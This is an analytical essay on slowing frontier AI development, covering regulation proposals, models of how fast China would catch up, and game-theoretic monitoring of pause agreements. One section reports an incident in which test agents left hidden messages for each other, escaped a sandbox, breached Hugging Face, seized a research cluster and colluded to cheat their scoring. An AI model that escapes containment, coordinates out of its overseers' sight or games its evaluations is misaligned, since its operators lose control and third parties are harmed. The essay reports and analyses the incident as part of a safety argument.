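1. A country's own frontier AI may cause a catastrophe, either because its operators lose control of it or because someone misuses it.
2. Building such a system before a rival does is no protection against it.
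3. The danger falls if people have more time to develop safeguards.
4. They would spend the extra time on safeguards.
5. So a country can make itself safer by slowing down, as long as this removes more danger than it adds by helping rivals.

The last step depends on numbers that nobody knows, but an invented example shows how it works. Suppose a country that races has a 10 per cent chance of disastrously losing control of its AI, and six more months of safety work would cut this to 5 per cent. The delay also makes its rival 10 percentage points more likely to win the race, and a rival that wins has a one in five chance of doing equally serious harm. The delay therefore lowers the risk by five percentage points and raises it by two, so it is worth it. If the country spends the six months on something other than safety work, the delay only adds two points of risk.

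New evidence for the first premise came in the summer of 2026, when a leading developer lost control of its AI for more than a week.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, in closed environments that should have had no internet access. It had relaxed some safeguards to see what the models could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents found a way to leave each other messages, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers, where they took a limited amount of private data. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

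Three outside researchers then spent a total of six days at OpenAI to work out why, and wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). According to Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July to help each other cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

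Within hours, the agents had found a way to cheat. But they wrongly believed that the scoring program would reject an answer if it detected cheating. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scoring worked so they could trick it. OpenAI's version of the program did not check for cheating, so the attack did not improve their scores. Impossible tasks seem to have been part of the problem. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was probably off limits. One of them paused, and another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

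OpenAI could have caught this much earlier. An agent left the first message on 12 May, and later that month one team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The managers handling a related outage in early July did not realise how important this was. Their engineers repaired the system, which happened to wipe the message board, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new board. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

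OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and promised to pace its models' capabilities when necessary to keep its safeguards ahead of them. One of the outside investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence, thought it might be the last warning anyone gets. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

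### Is the danger speculative?

The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. It shows that agents can act against their operators' intentions for days without the operators noticing, but not that they could bring down a country. The outside researchers studied the agents' behaviour, not the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, so most of what the public knows about those safeguards comes from OpenAI.

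In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by AI Snake Oil before the attack, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies. They warned that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, like electricity. OpenAI's account gives their view some support. The company had relaxed its safeguards, and one team saw warning signs that the people in charge did not understand. These are ordinary failures, and better management might have prevented the attack without a slowdown.

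Their objection is much stronger against a permanent ban than against a short delay, because a company that waits six weeks over a danger that turns out to be imaginary has lost only that time. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, suggested that companies act before the evidence is complete by adopting rough safety practices early and revising them as they learn more. A slowdown that a government can shorten or extend fits this approach well. But Karnofsky also thought that a mature understanding of AI's risks could take decades, so anyone who hopes to make AI safe with a few extra months has to explain why that would be enough.

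### Five ways to slow down

Slowdowns differ in what they stop and when they end. The examples below are all from the autumn of 2026.

| Form | What stops | When it ends | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | One step with one model, such as its training or release | After some weeks, often when the company is satisfied | Anthropic moved the start of its next model's main training run from November to January |
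| Waiting period | One particular use of each new model | After a fixed number of days | Anthropic will wait 14 days before a new frontier model helps to make later ones more capable |
| Pacing | Only advances for which the safeguards are not ready | When the safeguards catch up | Amodei wants regulators to block models that become more capable without becoming safer |
| Pause | All development of advanced AI | When a stated condition is met | Senator Bernie Sanders wants development to stop until a new regulator has written rules |
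| Ban | A particular kind of AI | Never, unless the law changes | Sanders also wants to outlaw superintelligence |

The security benefit of a slowdown also depends on whether it covers research or only releases. Elon Musk, who endorsed Amodei's call, doubted that research would slow down but said companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would reduce misuse by outsiders, but it would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because most of the agents ran on an internal model.

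### The employees' letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools for pacing AI. By the next day more than 1,200 people had signed (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

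The letter says that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026), but it does not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI endorsed it in similarly cautious terms, writing that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, gives a good reason to prepare early. If governments and companies have not worked out how to slow down by the time they need to, they may fail to coordinate or have to use much cruder methods.

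Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast that the industry might have to pace AI to give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels". He had been a leading supporter of acceleration, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter is useful evidence that many people who build frontier AI think they may need to slow it down. It is weaker evidence that they would accept the sacrifices involved, because signing it required very little of them.

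### Why Amodei changed his mind

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. He says AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. He also worries that this process, which he calls recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. An outside measurement by METR supports his claim about speed, finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*.

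His second reason is the attack on Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The July attack showed that agents would behave this way, but his claim that they could soon do so on such a scale is a forecast.

Amodei thinks slowing down would be more useful now than in 2023. When people called for a pause then, he writes, nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so using them to study the dangers of later AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal. If slowing down gave researchers an extra year or two before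 AI reached critical levels of capability, and they spent it on alignment, he believes they could greatly reduce the danger.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build AI first, he thinks AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever lost that last belief. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei never explains why he thinks safe AI is possible or how he would find out that he was wrong. This is a serious gap, since Amodei's case for pacing over a pause depends on that belief.

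Slowing down would delay AI's benefits, which is an argument against it. If better AI would bring cures sooner, more people may die with every month of delay. Amodei knows the harm of a late cure from experience, because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. But slowing down only postpones these benefits, and scientists can use existing models in the meantime. A serious accident might also set AI back by much more than a few months.

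### Five principles for a law

Amodei's November essay proposes a law with five parts, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details:

1. Companies would assess a frontier model's risks when they start to train it or use it internally, as well as before they release it. They would also report serious incidents.
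2. Government agencies or licensed testers would check models for dangers in biology, hacking, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company would have to accept the independent evaluators that Amodei proposed in September, who would work much as bank supervisors do.
4. For the first 60 to 90 days, a much more capable new model could not help to improve future frontier models, except in safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
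5. Regulators would block models that passed certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

The first three parts would help outsiders see what companies are doing, but would slow them down only if a regulator found a problem. The fourth would slow them down even if no regulator did, by giving people two or three months to study each model before it helped to build its successor. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares this part to the control rods that keep a nuclear reaction from running away.

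The fifth is pacing in the strict sense. Amodei would rather limit capability than computing power, but he proposes no specific limits and would leave them to a qualified agency. The agency would have to measure both capability and safety reliably, which is difficult when models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think such measurement is not yet possible. They warn that companies would carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval", according to Common Dreams.

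### What Anthropic has done itself

Anthropic has already started to slow down on its own, though it calls its measures experiments rather than permanent commitments. It delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, and says it will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its security by January. Amodei says no incident caused the delay. Anthropic has also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it gets better at spotting misuse.

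Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and more than 100 others will follow. It found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. This is some evidence for the fourth premise, that people would spend extra time on safeguards. But the figure comes from Anthropic itself and does not show how serious the problems were. The company might also have fixed many of them without a delay.

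The 14-day wait is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. Global News sees this as a sign of investor pressure. The short wait may also show why he wants a law, because a company that waits three months alone could fall far behind its competitors. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

### Does Anthropic have something to gain?

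Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, 11 days before Amodei's essay appeared. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post in a software engineer's newsletter, points out that nobody outside the company can check the delay, because only Anthropic knew when training should have begun and only Anthropic will decide when it is ready. The company had already described the delay as a risk to investors in its October share prospectus. The post accepts that something was delayed, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

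Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, has a broader objection. According to Freedom Bunker, he thinks companies that can afford large legal teams will write the rules and shut everyone else out. Regulation often has this problem, but this plan is less prone to it than most. Anthropic's proposed rules from June would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A small company making AI videos is very unlikely to be covered. A newcomer competing at the frontier eventually would be, and it would then face the same costs with less money. On the other hand, the waiting period would most hurt whichever company had the best new model, which is often Anthropic.

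Le Pogam also asks who would watch the regulator. Amodei's plan would let officials stop a company from training or using its own models, and a government could abuse that power. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic shows the worry is realistic. A law could reduce the danger by letting companies appeal to a court and making regulators publish their reasons.

The strongest evidence against Anthropic is its lobbying. Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with many of the proposals in Amodei's essay but says Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, an October draft written by the industry. The draft would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. The essay, by contrast, calls for federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed and for companies to remain liable for harm they cause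 carelessly. Anthropic has backed weaker state transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois.

Bullock proposes writing the strong bill that Amodei describes to test whether Anthropic would support it. Until that happens, his suspicion seems reasonable, but it concerns what the company will do. A waiting period would slow AI by the same amount whether or not Amodei was sincere in proposing it.

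### Is pacing too weak?

Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, calls the proposed waiting periods "too fast" and says nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from speeding up dramatically.

A rough calculation supports him. In September, Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. Four 90-day waits add up to about a year, so the law would take at least four generations of models to gain even that much. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the previous model could keep helping with research during each wait. If AI already nearly doubles the speed of Anthropic's progress, the time saved in the rest of each cycle could easily cancel out the time spent waiting.

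Amodei can answer that an agency could extend the wait and that the fifth principle has no time limit, so a regulator could in theory hold a model back for years. But the plan's effectiveness then depends on the regulator, and he has not said how dangerous a model would have to be before the regulator should stop it. The plan is a reasonable way to give researchers time to study each new model, but it is not enough to prevent superintelligence from arriving before anyone can control it unless regulators are willing to hold models back for a long time.

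### The case against racing to superintelligence

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in AI Frontiers in April 2025 that no country should race to superintelligence. They criticized Amodei, among others, for writing that superintelligence could give the United States and its allies an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the dominance America had after the Soviet Union fell. They call this a trap because, in their view, if superintelligence is powerful enough to make racing worthwhile, the race is too dangerous to win.

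They identify three dangers. A rival that expected to lose might attack first, a risk that Aschenbrenner also recognised. The leading country might lose control of a system stronger than any army, and would have little time to prevent this because winning requires extremely fast progress. If it avoided both, a few people at home would control something more powerful than the country's own armed forces. Congress could not oversee these people effectively and courts could not enforce rulings against them, so a race meant to protect American democracy from China could end that democracy.

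The third danger is the most original part of the argument because it remains even if the technology works perfectly and China never responds. It assumes that one small group would control the system. If several companies had similar models, as they do now, no group could dominate so easily, although the leader would also have less of an advantage over China. More generally, people who doubt that AI will ever give anyone a decisive advantage have less reason both to race and to fear that winning would destroy their democracy.

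Katzke and Futerman concluded that the United States and China face a "trust dilemma", in which each prefers that neither race and will race only if it expects the other to. They also thought that intelligence agencies could easily spot a superintelligence project by its huge data centres and electricity use. This looks less convincing now that companies run enormous data centres to serve ordinary customers, because an outsider may not be able to tell whether one of them is also training a superintelligent system.

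### The Sanders-Casar bill

On 3 September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI in the meantime. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He said that when you are racing towards a cliff, easing off the accelerator is not enough: "You hit the brakes". The same day, a Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced a much milder bill to create voluntary standards for the safe use of AI agents, Common Dreams reports.

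*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's official summary of their bill, describes a ban on building or using two kinds of AI system. One matches or exceeds human mental abilities across a broad range of tasks, or could do so after easy changes. The other could plan and carry out the overthrow of humanity or the US government. The ban would last until a new federal agency had written rules and set up a process for reviewing models. The agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence that someone built. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty similar to that for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

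The bill deals with the objection that pacing is too weak, but its first definition is very broad. It covers AI that only matches humans, which is not what most people mean by "superintelligence". Since a few experts think such AI already exists, a court might find that the ban covers models companies sell today. That would permanently give up many of the benefits Amodei wants to keep. The second definition is closer to the danger that worries the bill's sponsors, though a regulator would need a reliable way to test for it.

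Sanders and Casar also want the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. But American companies would have to pause as soon as the law took effect, even without those agreements, while Chinese companies could continue until their own government stopped them.

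## How much of its lead does a country lose if it slows down alone?

Opponents of a slowdown think that a bill like Sanders and Casar's would give China the lead. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the country could not have a moratorium on AI without losing its edge over China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). But people often use the same argument against much milder measures, and how much of its lead the United States would lose depends heavily on the measure. Rules that make companies test their models probably shorten the lead by a few days. A complete halt might eliminate it in about a year.

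### Safety rules cost days

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates the cost of the safety rules Americans were debating in 2025. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law had much the same requirements. The largest companies would have to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could hack infrastructure or help make biological weapons, and tell the government about any that could.

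These tests are cheap compared with training a model. Alexander puts the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that do similar work, at about $5 million and $15 million. If OpenAI had to spend $25 million, that would be at most 0.1 per cent of the cost of training GPT-6, which he expected to be $25 billion or more. People at AI companies told him the true figure was nearer 1 per cent, because the rules would also take up staff time and cause delays. He allows another 1 per cent for the next round of demands, such as outside audits and checks on where chips are.

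Alexander says the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China, so rules that raised the cost of training by 2 per cent would cut that advantage to about 9.8 times. He thinks a tenfold advantage amounts to a lead of one to two years. If equal multiples of computing power are worth equal amounts of time, the country would lose three to six days of that lead. Even if the rules made training 10 per cent more expensive, it would lose only two to four weeks. By contrast, he cites an estimate that selling China advanced chips could reduce the advantage to about twofold, which by the same calculation would shorten the lead by 8 to 17 months.

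This estimate wrongly counts delay as a monetary cost. A company that has to wait 90 days before using a new model loses up to 90 days, however little the tests cost. The estimate is therefore convincing for testing and disclosure rules but of little use for assessing waiting periods like the one Amodei proposes.

Rules for everyone who uses AI could also do harm beyond their direct cost. Under Colorado's AI Act of 2024, schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI to make decisions must check every year whether it discriminates. Alexander worries that small organisations would give up on AI rather than deal with such rules, and he thinks China is counting on winning the race to adopt AI. The safety bills mostly don't apply to these users. The bills might even lengthen the American lead, since SB 53 makes companies report how they protect unreleased models from theft.

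### What happens after a halt

A halt is a much bigger step than a testing rule. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a mathematical model to calculate how long a leader could stop before a follower caught up. Gan assumes that the follower's own research adds a fixed amount, *a*, to its capability each month. Learning from the leader, or diffusion, adds δG, where G is the gap in capability and δ is the share of that gap closed each month by copying. The follower's total speed is therefore *a* + δG.

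When the leader stops, the gap begins to close at this speed. But as it closes, the follower has less left to copy, so it slows down. It draws level after

T = ln(1 + u) / δ months, where u = δG / *a*

ln is the natural logarithm, and u is how much the follower was gaining from diffusion, relative to its own research, when the leader stopped.

Nobody can observe u or δ directly, so Gan infers them from the lead and the catch-up time. If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, the lead is G / (*a* + δG), the time the follower needs to cover the gap at its current speed. The ratio of the catch-up time to the lead is (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u, which depends only on u. With a lead of 6 months and a catch-up time of 12 months, the ratio is 2, so u is about 3.9 and δ is about 0.13 a month. Diffusion then supplies u / (1 + u) of the follower's progress, or about 80 per cent.

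If the gap is 100 points on some scale of capability, the follower gains 16.7 points a month before the halt, 13.3 by copying and 3.4 by its own research. In the first six months after the leader stops, the follower closes 69 points of the gap. By then it is gaining only 7.5 points a month, and the last 31 points take another six months.

A country with a six-month lead could therefore stop for about a year before the follower caught up, but after three months it would already have lost about two-fifths of its advantage in capability. A country that wants to stay ahead in hacking, for example, may care more about the size of that advantage than about how long it lasts.

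Gan also has a more detailed version in which computing power keeps growing, better AI speeds up research, and a leader that is overtaken can sometimes regain the lead. A leader that waited three years while the follower raced would fall behind after one year, but it would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It would recover because it would restart with far more computing power and because the follower, once ahead, would have nobody to copy. That recovery matters little if the follower can do serious harm during its two years ahead.

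### Slowing down without stopping

A leader that slows down without stopping may keep part of its lead. At half its former speed, the leader in the example gains 8.3 points a month. The follower is still faster at first, but it slows as the gap shrinks. At a gap of about 37 points, both move at the same speed and the gap stops shrinking. If the leader then stopped, the follower could catch up in about 6.8 months instead of 12.

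This takes time. After a year at half speed, the gap would still be about 50 points and the catch-up time about 8.2 months. The table applies Gan's formulas to other speeds in the same example.

| Leader's speed compared with before | Where the gap settles, compared with before | Catch-up time at that gap |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100% | 12 months |
| Three-quarters | 69% | 9.8 months |
| Half | 37% | 6.8 months |
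| A quarter | 6% | 1.6 months |
| A tenth | The follower overtakes after about 16 months | None |
| Complete halt | The follower overtakes after 12 months | None |

Slowing down a little is therefore much less dangerous than slowing down a lot. The leader keeps some lead as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower can through its own research, which in this example is about a fifth of the leader's former speed. If the leader goes slower than that, the follower eventually overtakes it.

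When the leader halves its speed, the follower ends up at half speed too. So if Chinese laboratories depend on copying as much as Gan assumes, the scholar who argued in The Conversation that slowing American AI would slow China's was right.

In the detailed version, Gan assumes that a company at full speed spends half its computing power on making its models more capable. The leader could cut this share to about 0.86 per cent and never be overtaken, partly because a company with a quarter of the computing power still does research half as fast. But a leader that cut this far would be barely ahead and would have almost no time to respond if the follower sped up.

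### When slowing down at home raises the risk

A country that makes its own AI safer can still make the world more dangerous. Gan imagines a period that begins when AI can do the work of machine-learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In this scenario, a leader moving at full speed gets through the period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance that its AI causes a catastrophe. If the follower races too, the chance of a catastrophe in either country is 80 per cent.

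To reduce the danger, the leader could slow down whenever its own monthly risk reaches a ceiling, or let companies use only older models for AI research. Without a follower, the ceiling would lower the risk from 75 to 65 per cent, and the older-models rule would lower it to 68. With the follower racing, the ceiling raises the global risk from 80 to 97 per cent, and the older-models rule raises it to 87.

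Both rules slow the leader most near the end of the period, when AI is most capable and dangerous. This gives the follower, which takes fewer precautions, time to reach the same level. Under the risk ceiling, the follower's share of the global risk rises from 13 to 47 percentage points.

| What the leader does while the follower races | Global risk if the first country to finish ends the danger | Global risk if the follower stays dangerous until it finishes too |
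|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Halts for 12 months and uses the time for safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Halts for 12 months and only serves customers | 71% | 96% |
| Limits research on capability to 5% of its computing power and gives 25% to safety | 41% | 86% |
| Uses only older models for research | 87% | 97% |
| Keeps its own risk below a monthly ceiling | 97% | 99% |

The result should worry supporters of pacing because some of them propose similar rules. *How to pace the US frontier*, published by AI Futures Project in August 2026, includes an option under which AI research could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Another option limits risk to around 1 per cent a month. Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days would work much like the nine-month rule, although it is far shorter.

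AI Futures Project prefers the limit on risk partly because it would slow companies late in the process, when more capable AI could help with safety research. Gan's result shows how that timing can backfire if a rival does not slow down too. AI Futures Project would relax the limit if China sped up. Doing so might avoid the worst outcomes, provided Americans noticed the speedup in time.

The benefits of slowing down also depend on what happens after the leader finishes. The low figures in the table are based on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other, perhaps by using its AI to defend everyone. If the follower carries on dangerously instead, even the 12-month halt for safety research leaves a 94 per cent risk. That falls to 47 per cent if the follower adopts half of what the leader learns about safety. A leader that slows down alone therefore has a strong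 reason to give away its safety research.

### How far to trust these numbers

None of these percentages is a forecast. *Agreements Have a Clock* is a working paper by a single author, Gan, who calls its inputs illustrative and discloses that Anthropic's Claude helped derive the algebra and write the code. The main formulas are simple enough to check by hand.

Gan's figure of a year for China to catch up is an assumption taken from AI Futures Project, as are the lead of four to eight months and the 75 per cent risk. The conclusion that diffusion supplies 80 per cent of the follower's progress therefore rests on that group's judgement, and nobody has measured the diffusion rate. If the catch-up time stayed at 12 months, diffusion would supply 94 per cent of the progress with a four-month lead and 58 per cent with an eight-month lead.

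The argument depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying. If copying supplied half of it and the lead were six months, a leader that halted would have about 8.3 months before China caught up, not 12. If China copied nothing, the leader would have only six. Beren doubts that distillation explains most of China's progress, which suggests a shorter time, but distillation is only one way of copying.

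Two other estimates are close to a year. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The Scramble: Getting in Position to Pace the Frontier*, guesses that China would need 10 to 14 months to reach the point where the United States stopped. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, estimates in *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American companies so closely. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but ChinaTalk's estimate measures something slightly different and builds on AI Futures Project's work, so these are not three separate measurements.

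### Can the United States afford to spend its lead?

Trump and his advisers think the United States cannot safely slow down alone. *With AI, what's more important for the U.S. — winning or safety?* (Kelly and Feng, 2026) describes their fear that China would promise to hold back, break the promise and use the time to overtake the United States. If estimates that the United States leads by about a year are roughly right, a short delay is unlikely to let China overtake it. The administration has also approved chip sales to China, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the United States cannot give up any of its lead.

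Amodei has been on both sides of this argument. In February 2025 he told ChinaTalk that the warning that China would jump ahead if America slowed down was "absolutely correct". Like Aschenbrenner, he wanted a lead of about two years and to spend perhaps six months of it on safety. He hoped export controls would provide that lead. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, also wants the country to build a lead and then use it to put safety first, according to GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*.

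The United States does not have a two-year lead. A quarter of a six-month lead, the share Amodei was willing to give up, is about six weeks. Anthropic has delayed its next main training run by at least that long, but one company's delay reduces the country's lead very little while Google and OpenAI are close behind. A law that slowed every American laboratory would reduce it much more.

Other analysts think the United States can slow down now without losing too much of its lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that its real advantage is in computing power, where it leads China by about nine to one. As AI gets better at research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once, and so make faster progress. That country could slow down for a while and then accelerate faster than its rival.

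Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power when the United States could not. If four American companies split the country's chips equally and China put all of its chips into one project, each American company would have only a little more than twice that project's computing power. Export controls could also fail, which would shrink the American advantage during the slowdown.

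How much of its lead a country loses also depends on how it slows down. ChinaTalk expects that the United States would lose a good part of its lead, but probably not all of it, if it limited computing power or the use of AI in research. Delaying the release of finished models might not reduce the lead at all. If Chinese laboratories gain about six months by following American ones, and American companies keep each model private for six more months, Chinese laboratories lose about six months of models to learn from. But this kind of delay does little to prevent loss of control over AI, and American hospitals and software developers would also have to wait for the models.

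The AI Futures Project argues that the United States could always speed up again if China were about to overtake it. This is the weakest part of the case for slowing down alone. Officials would have to know how far behind China was, and the CIA's best guess for the date of the first Soviet atomic test was almost four years late. An error of even six months would be serious when China needs only about a year to catch up. *The Scramble* argues that a president would worry about hidden Chinese data centres for this reason, and that the United States could begin to slow down alone but should not go very far without China.

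AI Futures Project also hopes that China might follow an American slowdown out of its own concern for AI safety, but the early signs are poor. Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* reports that the state newspaper China Daily called Amodei's September proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at Trivium, thinks Beijing takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. American supporters of pacing also often promise to keep China behind, which makes China less likely to follow.

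Better security would make slowing down alone less risky, whatever China does. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion extends the longest safe halt from 12 months to about 15, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds less than a month and a half. AI Futures Project suggests that a country that slowed its research while rushing to secure its models might end up with a larger lead, because at present China could steal a superhuman AI soon after an American company built it. But if American companies slowed down without improving their security, China could still steal their best models, and the companies would be producing fewer new ones to regain their lead.

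## Could rival countries slow down together?

If the country leading in AI stops alone, it loses part of its lead every month. If China stopped as well, the United States could keep its lead and still have time for safety research, so people who want a long slowdown usually hope for an agreement. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, for example, the two countries would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would stop advancing in 2035, when AI matches the top human experts, and start again in 2040. But each country might do even better by secretly continuing while the other kept its promise.

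### Why both countries race

Gan describes this problem as a game in which each country decides whether to pause or advance. The table shows one country's score. The rival faces the same choice and the same scores.

| | The rival pauses | The rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| The country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| The country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

If its rival pauses, a country scores 2.5 by pausing too and 3.2 by advancing in secret. If its rival advances, the country scores 0.6 by pausing and 1.0 by advancing too. Advancing scores higher in both cases, so both countries advance and score 1.0 each, although each would score 2.5 if both paused.

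Gan uses illustrative scores, with survival worth 1 point and control over advanced AI worth 4. The two countries share control equally unless only one advances, in which case that country takes all of it. The chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 points from a country's score and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each therefore scores 90 per cent of 3 points, minus 0.2, which is 2.5. A country that secretly advances while the other pauses scores 80 per cent of 5 points, minus 0.8, which is 3.2.

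Nobody knows what scores either government would put in the table, and Gan says no evidence guides the values for survival and control. Different scores could make the problem much easier. In Katzke and Futerman's "trust dilemma", for example, each country only needs reassurance that the other will hold back. Gan's version is harder because each country is tempted to cheat even when it trusts its rival.

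### How monitoring changes the choice

Suppose the two countries agree to pause AI development and pay for inspections. If one country cheats and inspectors catch it in time, the other starts developing again and both end up in a race, which scores 1.0 for each. The threat to restart is believable because racing scores more than waiting while the rival advances. If nobody catches the cheating in time, the country that cheated scores 3.2.

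The time available is the response window, *w*, measured in months. If inspectors would find a secret programme *m* times a month on average, the chance that they miss it for the whole window is e^(−*mw*). A cheat can therefore expect a score of 1.0 + 2.2e^(−*mw*). Complying is at least as good if this is no more than 2.5, which means

*m* ≥ 0.383 / *w*, where 0.383 = ln(2.2 / 1.5)

This is the least monitoring that deters cheating. A shorter window requires more of it.

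There is also a limit on how much monitoring each country will pay for. In the example, monitoring costs each country 27*m*. A country gains 1.5 points from mutual restraint compared with a race, so it will sign only if 27*m* is no more than 1.5, or

*m* ≤ 0.0556

An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring would deter cheating without its burden outweighing the agreement's benefits. This requires a window of at least 0.383 / 0.0556, or about 6.89 months.

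At the start of the pause, China would need 12 months to catch up with a United States that had stopped. Inspectors would therefore have 12 months to catch a secret Chinese programme, which is easily long enough for the agreement to work. They would have only a 32 per cent chance of catching it in that time, but that is enough to deter cheating because China would lose about twice as much if it were caught as it would gain if it succeeded.

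A real government would probably want a cheat's chance of success to be much lower than 68 per cent. By the same formula, each country would lose 5.2 points if monitoring cut that chance to 10 per cent, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. Gan's monitoring works only if both governments weigh the odds as the game assumes, so it gives little protection against a reckless leader.

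### Why the agreement runs out of time

During a pause, companies would still install more chips to serve customers and do safety research. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so the later a country starts cheating, the more chips it has to cheat with and the less time it needs to catch up, even though the gap between the two countries' AI has not changed.

| Months since the pause began | Response window in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Score after paying for it |
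|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The window falls to 6.89 months in month 18.9. After that, each country would do better to race than to keep paying for inspections, but Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years.

The date moves a lot when the assumptions change:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement works |
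|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never works |
| A country needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Copying supplies 41 per cent of China's progress, not 81 per cent | 2.5 |
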